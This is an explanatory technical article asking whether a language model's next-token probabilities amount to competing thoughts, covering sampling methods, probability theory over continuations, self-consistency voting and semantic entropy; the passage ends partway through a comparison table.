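# Whether a language model's next-token distribution is a set of competing thoughts

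## How a language model picks each token, and three claims about it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token, or small piece of text, at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and a selection rule picks one to add to the text. The reader sees only the resulting text, but the probabilities also cover a vast number of other texts the model could have written from the same start. Some writers describe the model as holding all of these texts at once, some more strongly than others. This description is relevant to how people read the long passages of reasoning that current models write before they answer, because each passage is one sample and another might have gone differently.

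Next-word prediction is much older than the networks that now do it well. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), traces it to the late 1940s, when Claude Shannon and the psychologists George Miller and Jennifer Selfridge formalised the task of guessing upcoming words in a text.

### From a sentence to a set of probabilities

Before the network can work on the unfinished sentence "The test came back", a program splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. English tokens mostly match whole words, so this sentence has four. The program splits words in other languages into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein.

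The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, first by mixing in information from earlier positions, an operation called attention, and then by processing each position separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Information flows only from left to right, so the hidden state at "came" can depend on "The test" but not on "back".

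After the last layer, the output stage uses only the hidden state at the final position, here the one at "back". Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Transformers* gives this stage in two steps. The network multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that yields one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits u into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

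The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The outcome is the next-token distribution. Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens or more. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose there are only four, with invented logits:

| Token | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 | With top-p at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
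| positive | 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| clean | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| late | −0.5 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |

### Picking one token

The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so it would produce "negative" every time. Jurafsky and Martin report that people rarely use it with large models because the text is generic and often repetitive. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would produce "negative" about 53 times in 100 and "late" about 4 times.

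Plain sampling picks an odd token fairly often, because a real vocabulary holds thousands of them and their tiny probabilities add up. In an example from the slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture, greedy decoding continues "The city of Paris is" with "the capital of France", while plain sampling continues it with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

Two common remedies are temperature and top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling. Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the leading tokens, and as it approaches 0 the result becomes greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least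 p, discards the rest and rescales. With p set to 0.9, "negative", "positive" and "clean" in the table together pass the threshold, so "late" drops out. The size of the set varies with the context, and Holtzman and colleagues put it at anywhere from one token to about a thousand. They prefer top-p to a rule that keeps a fixed number of candidates because of this variation.

These settings matter for anyone who wants to read the probabilities as strengths of thought. "Positive" has a little over half the probability of "negative" at temperature 1 and less than a third at 0.5. The layers' computation is the same at both temperatures, and only a setting applied after them changes. It is therefore natural to study the distribution at temperature 1 with nothing cut off, since the network itself produces that one.

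### What the next step receives

Suppose "positive" is drawn. The text is now "The test came back positive", and the network computes a new distribution for the next token. The new input does not record that "negative" was the most probable token and "positive" the second, or what their probabilities were. The network would compute the same distribution if a person had typed those five words.

There is a complication. In practice the software does not reprocess the whole text at every step. As *Transformers* explains, it stores some of the vectors that each layer computed at earlier positions, called keys and values, and attention at later positions reads from them. So part of the work that produced the weights on "negative" and "positive" stays in use after the draw. But the network would compute those stored vectors again from the text alone. The store saves time, and it holds no record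 of which token won the draw beyond the text itself. (Some experimental systems do feed several candidates back at once, blended into a single "soft token".)

The model writes only one token at each step, whatever the distribution contained. The alternatives remain available to later steps only to the extent that the network can work them out again from the text.

### Reasoning traces

Current models usually write a lot of text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before answering a hard question. It often reads like the work of a person who makes a plan, tries a case, notices a mistake and starts again. Many products show it under a label such as "thinking". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that names like "reasoning traces" and "thinking traces" suggest that the text resembles the steps a human would take and shows how the model thinks. They call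 the metaphor dangerous, arguing that it confuses people about what the models are and leads to questionable research.

The trace can affect the answer because each of its tokens goes back in as input, so a number worked out in the fourth line is available in the ninth. This partly explains why the reading is tempting, and producing such text before the solution has become a standard way to raise performance on reasoning tasks. But the trace is drawn in the same way as "positive" was, so it may be only one of several the model could as easily have written. Running the model again on the same question may produce a different trace, with another plan and perhaps another answer. A separate worry is that the trace may be a poor report of the computation that produced it. Nothing in the procedure forces the words to describe that computation, and the layers do a great deal of work between tokens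 that never appears as text.

### Tools for looking at distributions and hidden states

Researchers often use entropy to measure how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is the sum of each probability times the logarithm of its inverse. With logarithms to base 2, the example distribution has an entropy of about 1.6 bits. Four equally likely tokens would give 2 bits, and a token with probability 1 would give 0. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the example's entropy to about 1.1 bits.

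A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, such as the next-token distributions before and after someone changes a word in the prompt. The best known, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between each token's two probabilities, weighting each token by its probability in the first distribution. It is 0 when the distributions match.

Researchers use other tools to examine the network's hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that they train to read some fact from those states, such as whether the text ahead will mention an illness. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The lecture notes *Interpretability* (Minneker, 2026) therefore separate the evidence that probes give about representation from the causal evidence that comes from patching, in which researchers overwrite a hidden state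 with one from another run and see whether the output changes.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the model's output stage to a hidden state from an earlier layer, giving a provisional next-token distribution for that layer. *Transformers* cautions that this does not always work, since training never required earlier layers to be readable by the output stage. Anthropic's newer J-Lens is meant to correct for this mismatch, but the forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the two methods on two small, old models and found that the logit lens did better at 33 of 34 layers.

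Researchers use "superposition" in two senses. When they say that a hidden state holds several candidate continuations "in superposition", they mean that it encodes a distribution over them. In interpretability work, the word more often means that a network packs many features into fewer dimensions, so that features share dimensions. A network could do this while representing only one continuation, so evidence for this second kind of superposition is not evidence that a model represents several continuations at once.

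### Where the picture of many continuations comes from

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) gave the picture its best-known form in *Multiversal views on language models*. While using OpenAI's GPT-3 to help write fiction, they noticed that sampling repeatedly from the same prompt, keeping all the results and continuing each one produces a branching tree of texts. They called the tree a multiverse and language models "multiverse generators", by analogy with Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in its own branch. A computer, however, generates only the branches that somebody asks it to run.

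Reynolds and McDonell also distinguished two kinds of uncertainty that a text can leave. In dynamic multiplicity, the situation is fixed but several futures could follow from it. In interpretational multiplicity, the text fits more than one situation. "The test came back" has both, because the test could be of a patient or a batch of steel, and either test could have more than one result. A model's continuations will include some for each reading, and they contradict one another.

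Their paper was mainly about an interface for exploring such trees. Branching after every fixed number of tokens worked badly, because at many points a single token has a probability above 99 per cent and forcing an alternative produces nonsense. They suggested drawing distinct tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold, so that the tree branches more where the next token is less certain. Five people tested the software and wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with it. This is evidence that the tree is useful to writers, but it doesn't show what the network does.

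Reynolds's tool became known as Loom. The project page for socketteer's *loom* lists commands for generating several continuations from any point in a text and for replacing a chosen token with its "counterfactual" alternatives. A later program of this kind, deepfates's *textile*, comes with the blunter claim that models give a probability distribution over all possible continuations and that chat interfaces hide this by sampling once.

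Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, extended the picture from stories to the characters that chatbots play. Their main example is twenty questions, in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. They argue that the chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without choosing an object at the start. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. As a remedy, they mention having the model write the object down in a monologue hidden from the player. A reasoning trace could serve this purpose. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) repeats the view that a model maintains a distribution over possible characters.

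### Three claims

Inferring from this picture that a language model thinks many thoughts at once relies on three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The output claim is that the model's distributions give a weight to every continuation. The weight of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the preceding tokens. Softmax gives no token a probability of exactly zero, so no continuation drops out. The definition of the model supports the claim, and an objection would have to find a fault in the arithmetic or show that the probabilities do not describe what the system does. Top-p comes close to such an objection because it sets most weights to zero, but it acts on the distribution after the network has finished. The output claim looks safe, and it would be equally true of a table of word counts adjusted to leave no zeros.

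According to the meaning claim, those weights can be grouped into rival lines of thought. In the example, "negative" and "clean" would usually report the same result and have a combined weight of 0.67, compared with 0.29 for "positive", while "late" leaves the result open. The claim gains support if different reasonable ways of sorting continuations, by final answer or by what they assert, produce similar groups with similar weights, and if the choice between groups depends on identifiable points in the text. It loses support if most of the spread in a distribution comes from wording, or if the groups depend on who does the sorting. Twenty questions is a favourable case because objects are easier to tell apart than arguments or plans.

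The processing claim is that the network works on several such lines at once while computing a single step. Neither the tree nor the regenerated answers can establish this. A chatbot that names a violin on one run and a kettle on the next may have encoded both objects throughout the game, neither until the player asked, or a single leading candidate that sampling happened to miss. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the model represents the candidates internally. It would support the claim if a probe could recover several different continuations from the hidden states, beyond the next token alone, and if weakening one of them lowered its probability while leaving its rivals in place. The claim would be doubtful if well-designed probes kept finding a single continuation even where resampling gives several, or if the alternatives could be read from hidden states but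 altering them did not change the output.

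## What probability theory says about the weight on a token

After "The test came back", the model assigned the token "negative" a probability of 0.53. That number is the combined probability of every continuation that begins with "negative", including some that go on to describe a second test with a positive result, so it is not simply the strength of a single thought that the result was negative.

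### A token's weight is a sum over continuations

The product of token probabilities behind the output claim is known as the chain rule. For a continuation made of the tokens i, j and k,

p(i, j, k) = p(i) × p(j | i) × p(k | i, j)

where the bar means "given". To find the combined weight of all continuations that begin with some token A, put A in first place and add up the products for every possible j and k:

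Σⱼ Σₖ p(A, j, k) = p(A) × Σⱼ [ p(j | A) × Σₖ p(k | A, j) ] = p(A)

The inner sum runs over a complete next-token distribution, so it equals 1. The sum over j then equals 1 for the same reason, and only p(A) remains. The same argument works for continuations of any length.

Texts of varying length need one more condition, because a model could keep writing without ever producing the special token that ends a text. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that the probabilities of all finished texts add up to 1 if the model is certain to write this end token by some maximum length.

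Conversely, next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over whole documents, as Cao and Vempala (2025) point out in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. If computation is unlimited, it makes no difference whether a model assigns probabilities to tokens or to documents.

### When the leading token and the leading text differ

Suppose a model can write only five continuations, with these invented probabilities:

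| First token | Continuation | Final answer | Probability | Squared and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | P | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| A | A2 | P | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| A | A3 | Q | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| A | A4 | Q | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| B | B1 | Q | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Token A has a probability of 0.60 and token B has 0.40, yet the most likely single continuation begins with B. Greedy decoding would choose A and produce a text with a probability of 0.15. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) classifies finding the most likely text from next-token probabilities as NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

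Temperature also affects tokens and whole texts differently. Setting it to 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. A's 0.60 becomes 0.36 and B's 0.40 becomes 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole continuations makes B more likely instead. A's four continuations then have 0.09 each, or 0.36 together, and B has 0.64.

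Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that low temperature is the same as sharpening whole texts. Low temperature adds up the continuations behind a token and then raises the total to a power, while sharpening whole texts raises each continuation to the power before adding, which penalises a token whose weight is thinly spread. They show that if one token's weight w splits evenly over N continuations and a rival token puts all its weight on one, then sharpening whole texts at power α puts the rival ahead when its weight exceeds w / N^(1−1/α). In the example the threshold is 0.60 / √4 = 0.30, and B has 0.40. At a power of 4, A gets 0.84 from low temperature and 0.07 from sharpening whole texts.

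Sorting by final answer gives P 0.30 and Q 0.70, because half of A's weight supports the same answer as B. Someone who saw only the next-token distribution would think that A and B stood for competing answers and that A's was more likely. The answers in this example are labeled, but real continuations have to be grouped by meaning, with paraphrases counted together.

### What a logit can contain about the future

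An energy-based model starts from whole texts. It gives each possible text a score and applies softmax to all of them at once. The score can be a sum of smaller ones, r(s, y), for adding token y to the text s. Blondel and colleagues prove that every such scoring function matches exactly one function q that gives the logits of a next-token model with the same distribution over texts, and the reverse. The two are related by

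q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y), with V(s) = log Σⱼ exp q(s, j)

Here s + y is the text with y added. The logit is the token's immediate score plus a log-sum over the logits of the next step. Each of those logits contains a log-sum for the step after it, and so on until the end token, which has only an immediate score. V therefore depends on every possible continuation. The same equation appears in reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, where V measures how good a given position is.

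In the example, let A and B both have immediate scores of 0. Four tokens can follow A, each with a score of log 0.15, and one token can follow B, with a score of log 0.40. Then V is log 0.60 after A and log 0.40 after B, and softmax gives A a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.40. Because their immediate scores are equal, this difference comes entirely from the tokens that can follow them.

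However, a different choice of scores gives the five continuations the same probabilities as before. Suppose A and B have immediate scores of log 0.60 and log 0.40, each token after A has a score of log 0.25, and the token after B has a score of 0. V is then 0 after both A and B, and the difference lies entirely in the immediate scores. Scoring functions and logit functions match one-to-one, but many scoring functions describe the same distribution. So we can't tell from a model's probabilities how much of a logit comes from the scores of later tokens.

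Blondel and colleagues use the match to defend next-token training against the charge that it is short-sighted. A next-token model and an energy-based model, which scores whole texts, have the same lowest possible loss, so a perfectly trained next-token model would take later tokens into account just as well as an energy-based one. If real models plan badly, the cause would then be the difficulty of reaching that minimum. In tests on artificial languages small enough to sum over every text exactly, both kinds of model reached the same loss.

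### Why this does not show a network listing futures

The match is between inputs and outputs, and different procedures can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to n without adding them up. Similarly, a network could produce 0.60 for A without representing any of A's four continuations separately. The probabilities of a token's continuations also add up to the token's probability in a table of word counts, which involves no looking ahead.

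The proof also treats each function as a table with a separate entry for every context and token, which a trained network has to approximate with a limited number of weights. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their result on training leaves out both approximation error and the difficulty of optimisation. They do show that if each logit is off by at most ε, the divergence from the intended distribution over texts of up to T tokens is at most 2Tε, though this bound is loose for a long reasoning trace.

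A network can't list every possible continuation to convert whole-text scores into logits, because the number of steps grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens. A network might still work with a handful of candidates, or with a learned summary of what tends to follow.

Some distributions also have next-token weights that are infeasible to compute. Cao and Vempala give the example of a prompt that states a large number and asks for its prime factors. A program can easily produce such documents by choosing two primes, multiplying them and writing the product first. A model that writes from left to right has to work out the factors from the product, which researchers generally assume is infeasible for products of two large random primes. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation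 via Sequential Sampling*, make the general point that the chain rule applies to every distribution but does not determine "the complexity of sampling those conditionals".

The sum derived above still holds. When a model writes the wrong factors, each token's weight equals the summed weights of the model's own continuations that begin with that token, even though those continuations are also wrong.

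There is some evidence on the other side. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising next-token loss in a recurrent neural network, an older design than the one described earlier, produces a model whose output is hard to tell from the training text over longer stretches. No test below a certain size that looks at the next k tokens can reliably tell the two apart, and the required network size grows only polynomially with k, regardless of document length. Good next-token prediction therefore requires getting longer stretches right too, which makes it plausible that networks carry information about what comes later. But the theorem is about output, and a network could satisfy it by following one continuation at a time.

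### Sampling by the weight of whole texts

Developers often follow next-token training with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Some researchers suspect that this mainly concentrates a model's output on texts to which it already gave high probability. Karan and Du asked whether sampling alone could produce a similar improvement. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw whole texts in proportion to their probability raised to a power, usually 4.

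Drawing from that distribution directly would require a sum over all possible texts. They avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling when only relative probabilities are available:

1. Write a block of text with the model.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and let the model rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare the old and new versions by their powered probabilities, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each one.
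4. Keep the new version if the comparison favours it, and otherwise keep it only with some probability.
5. After ten attempts, add another block of 192 tokens and repeat.

The comparison uses a ratio, so the impossible sum cancels out.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6 per cent with plain sampling, 69.0 per cent at low temperature, 74.8 per cent with power sampling and 78.5 per cent after reinforcement learning on similar problems. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it solved 51.2 per cent at low temperature, 57.3 per cent with power sampling and 53.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. Low temperature accounts for most of the improvement over plain sampling, and weighing whole texts adds about six points on each test. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates almost nine times as many tokens as plain sampling.

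Later work reduced the computation the method needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a sampler for the same target that runs 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that the powered distribution differs from the original mainly at a few clustered points where the next-token distribution has high entropy. At most other points, one token is already far more probable than the rest, so raising probabilities to a power changes little.

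Likely texts are not always good ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling scored 10.0 per cent, the same as standard sampling and slightly below greedy decoding. Across the AIME problems, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share ending in repetition nearly doubled, to 13.1 per cent. Power sampling favours text with a high probability under the model, whether or not the reasoning is sound, and repeated text can have a high probability.

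### Adding up over reasoning traces

Anyone who wants an answer from a model usually cares little which of several sound derivations it writes. Probability theory handles this by treating the reasoning trace as a hidden variable, something that affects the result but is summed out of it. For a question x, a trace z and an answer a,

m(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(a | x, z)

The probability of an answer is a sum over traces, in which each trace adds its own probability times the probability of the answer after that trace. In the example with five continuations, this sum was 0.70 for Q. Any one written trace may have a tiny probability even when its answer is by far the most likely.

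Nobody can add up all the traces, but sampling them gives an estimate, because more probable traces turn up more often. Sampling from partway through a trace estimates the answer probabilities at that point. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 traces per question, discarded the reasoning and took the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 per cent with greedy decoding to 74.4 per cent. The much weaker UL2-20B went from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent. They sampled PaLM at a temperature of 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so the share of samples giving each answer estimates its probability under those settings, not under the model's unaltered distribution.

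When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the full probability of its text, PaLM's accuracy fell to 59.9 per cent. Probable traces are already sampled more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice. With samples drawn at temperature 1, an answer's total would on average equal the sum of its traces' squared probabilities, which amounts to sharpening the distribution over whole texts. A single short trace can also outweigh many long ones, because every extra token lowers a text's probability. When they adjusted for length, the weights became nearly equal and accuracy returned to 74.1 per cent.

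Voting favours the answer with the most weight, which may not be the correct one. In the five-continuation example, a single sample gives Q 70 per cent of the time, and a majority of 11 samples gives Q about 92 per cent of the time. Voting therefore helps if Q is correct, but if P is correct, it lowers accuracy from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes this effect on hard science questions, where neither agreement among a few samples nor token-level entropy could identify the questions on which voting would lower accuracy.

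The benefit has also shrunk as models have improved. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that accuracy on newer models stops rising after relatively few samples and sometimes falls with more. Reasoning also changes the distribution of answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode switched on and off, which leaves the network's weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on AIME, the chance of a match rose from 9.6 to 19.3 per cent.

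Agreement among many traces can reflect an error that the model makes repeatedly. Reasoning also made errors rarer, and the set of problems on which the vote could go either way shrank by a factor of about 2.7. Althoubi then tested whether measures of the model's confidence could improve the vote. Across 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, none reliably beat a plain count of the votes.

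### Sharpening the answer instead of the text

Power sampling treats two derivations of the same answer as competitors. Suppose all four of A's continuations ended in P. P would have probability 0.60 and Q 0.40, but squaring the probability of each whole text and renormalizing would reduce P to 0.36, because no single derivation of P is very likely. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, argue that this distribution over whole texts is the wrong target for reasoning models. They first add up the probabilities of the traces that reach each answer, then raise each total to a power. Squaring the totals would give P 0.69. As the power grows, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, just as that answer's chance of winning a vote does as the number of samples grows.

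Their method does not need to compare finished answers. When the power is a whole number K, the powered weight of an answer equals an average over groups of K independent traces, in which the answer's probabilities after each trace are multiplied together:

m(a | x)ᴷ = average of p(a | x, z₁) × … × p(a | x, z_K)

The algorithm therefore samples several traces and then writes one shared answer. To choose each token, it multiplies the probabilities the model gives a candidate after each trace in a group, combines the groups, and draws from the rescaled result. Groups that gave a higher probability to the answer so far get more weight. A token is more likely to be drawn if it is likely after many different traces.

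This suits computer code, where two programs can do the same thing without matching character for character and a vote would split between them. Arzhantsev and colleagues report these percentages for Qwen3-4B with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The vote and this version of marginal sharpening both used 32 traces:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ (code) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 70.9 | 84.3 | 26.6 |
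| Power sampling | 64.8 or 69.4 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
| Majority vote | 84.8 | 88.4 | 27.4 |
| Marginal sharpening | 84.2 | 91.5 | 30.9 |

The two reported figures for power sampling on MATH-500 differ, but both are below plain sampling. Marginal sharpening clearly beats voting on code, but simple voting remains slightly ahead on mathematics, where software can check whether two answers are equal. Marginal sharpening leads power sampling only slightly on LiveCodeBench, but it is much faster. On HumanEval+, it took about 3 minutes per problem, while power sampling took 115.

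The method is fast partly because Arzhantsev and colleagues leave out a sum over all the ways the answer could continue. An exact version would multiply each token's score by this sum, which is much like the future term in Blondel and colleagues' equation. To see how much the omission mattered, they ran a slower version that partly corrects for it, using Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench. Both versions produced usable code for 62 problems. The programs were identical for 41 of them, and the other 21 differed in things like variable names or how the same logic was written.

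## Why weights on tokens are not yet weights on thoughts

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of France?" with one of six texts, each with a probability of one sixth:

- Paris.
- It's Paris.
- The capital of France is Paris.
- France's capital is Paris.
- It's Lyon.
- The capital of France is Lyon.

The numbers are invented, and current models rarely get this question wrong. A reader sees two answers, Paris with a weight of two thirds and Lyon with one third. In the next-token distribution, however, "It" and "The" have a third each, and "Paris" and "France" have a sixth each. The answer Paris can begin with any of these four tokens, and "It" and "The" each lead to Paris half the time and to Lyon half the time. The entropy of the first token is 1.92 bits, but drawing it reduces the uncertainty about the city by only 0.25 bits on average, because the rest of the entropy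 is about phrasing.

### Wordings that compete for probability

Probabilities add up to 1, so each wording of an answer takes probability away from the others. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*, which dealt with multiple-choice tests. Researchers often scored these tests by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the listed options. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower one. Since "USA" and "U.S. of A." name the same country, these probabilities can't be read as strengths of belief about which country has the most people.

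Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". This measures how much the question raises the option's probability, so a rare phrase can still score well. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0 to 66.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, and from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. But on the easier half of ARC, also a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent. The correction therefore doesn't reliably recover an answer that wording had hidden.

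*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition between wordings can't change which option wins if all unlisted texts together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if those options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 and the unlisted texts total 0.15, the second option would lose even if every unlisted text were a paraphrase of it.

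### Entropy over meanings

Free-form answers have no list of options, so researchers have to find the groups among the answers themselves. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. One of their examples is a model that names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib on some runs and a similar but incorrect one on others. The method has three steps:

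1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Compare each answer with one member of every existing group. If each of the two entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts its own.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute their entropy.

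A second language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, is given the question when it judges entailment. "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

For the six texts above, the entropy over wordings is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. The entropy over meanings is

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.92 bits

The remaining 1.67 bits are uncertainty about how to phrase each answer. A simpler version of the method ignores the probabilities and uses each group's share of the samples. It gives the same 0.92 bits here, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well in practice.

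"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested whether high entropy predicts wrong answers to trivia, biology, general knowledge and simple maths questions. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, entropy over meanings (semantic entropy) scored 0.790 and entropy over wordings scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.687.

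This result supports the claim about meaning. Grouping discards information, yet the grouped weights predict mistakes better than the ungrouped ones, which suggests that much of the discarded variation was only in phrasing. But the method can't detect an error that a model makes every time, because all the samples then fall into one group and the entropy is zero.

### How good the groups are

The groups are only as accurate as the entailment judgments used to form them. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested the small entailment models that many studies use. They used pairs of correct answers where one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Equivalent answers should score close to 1 for similarity, but these pairs averaged 0.29. A general-purpose tool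 for comparing sentences made the opposite error, giving an average score of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other and differed only in the key fact.

Hoche and colleagues then trained a model to judge whether two texts give the same answer to a given question. Substituting it into existing methods improved error prediction in 120 of 126 tests, and the best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. A large language model can also group answers well when they are short. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found this grouping about 94 per cent accurate on brief factual questions, with most errors coming from wordy refusals to answer. Groups based on a language model's entailment judgements matched human groupings less closely in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*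 (2025), scoring between 0.71 and 0.86 on several measures where 1 is a perfect match.

Small samples cause a separate error. If a model answers "Lille" 5 per cent of the time, a set of ten samples will miss it about 60 per cent of the time. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that such omissions make estimates of semantic entropy too low, whether researchers use probabilities or counts.

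Better judges and larger samples can reduce all of these errors, but they can't determine how fine the groups should be. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes a method with an explicit threshold for this, which someone has to choose. A low value requires close agreement in meaning, while a high value allows broad conceptual groups.

### Whether the grouped weights match success rates

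A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) applied this standard to groups of answers. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, reduced each to a short standard form and took the share of the most common one as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on trivia and maths questions. Base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, were well calibrated in nearly every test where they answered in a word or a sentence. Small base models were as well calibrated as large ones.

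Nobody had trained these models to be calibrated about meanings, so the result needs an explanation. Suppose a model puts 70 per cent on its leading answer across many questions, but that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. They conjecture that training finds these adjustments when they are easy to learn, which requires the network to have some estimate, before it writes anything, of how its answers will divide among meanings.

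To test the conjecture, they added a small set of trainable weights to several Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each answer. Where this worked well, the original model also tended to be well calibrated. This is weak evidence for the processing claim too, because it suggests that information about several possible answers is available before the model begins to answer. However, the added weights had to learn to extract that information, and a network could estimate how its answers will divide without working on each answer separately.

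In the same tests, base models' calibration broke down when they reasoned before answering maths questions. On school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but far fewer of the samples gave that answer than its accuracy would justify. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that calibration would fail here because a model that needs to reason can't estimate its final answer in advance.

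### Temperature and the rule for adding up

Changing the temperature changes the weights on meanings, and a setting meant to favour the most likely tokens can weaken the leading answer. In the earlier example with five continuations, token A led equally to answers P and Q, while token B led only to Q. A temperature of 0.5 raises A's probability from 0.60 to 0.69, which lowers Q's from 0.70 to 0.65.

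*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of temperature matters for models trained to follow instructions. It compares temperatures of 1 and 0.5, both common in earlier work, with a temperature fitted on separate questions. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct answering questions about a short passage, count-based semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.57 at temperature 1, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.78 at the fitted temperature.

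They also compared seven rules for turning sampled answers into weights on groups and concluded that none was best throughout. The rules can disagree about which answer leads. Take six samples, four for Paris and two for Lyon, and suppose that the average probability per token is 0.6 in each Paris answer and 0.8 in each Lyon answer:

| Rule | Paris | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
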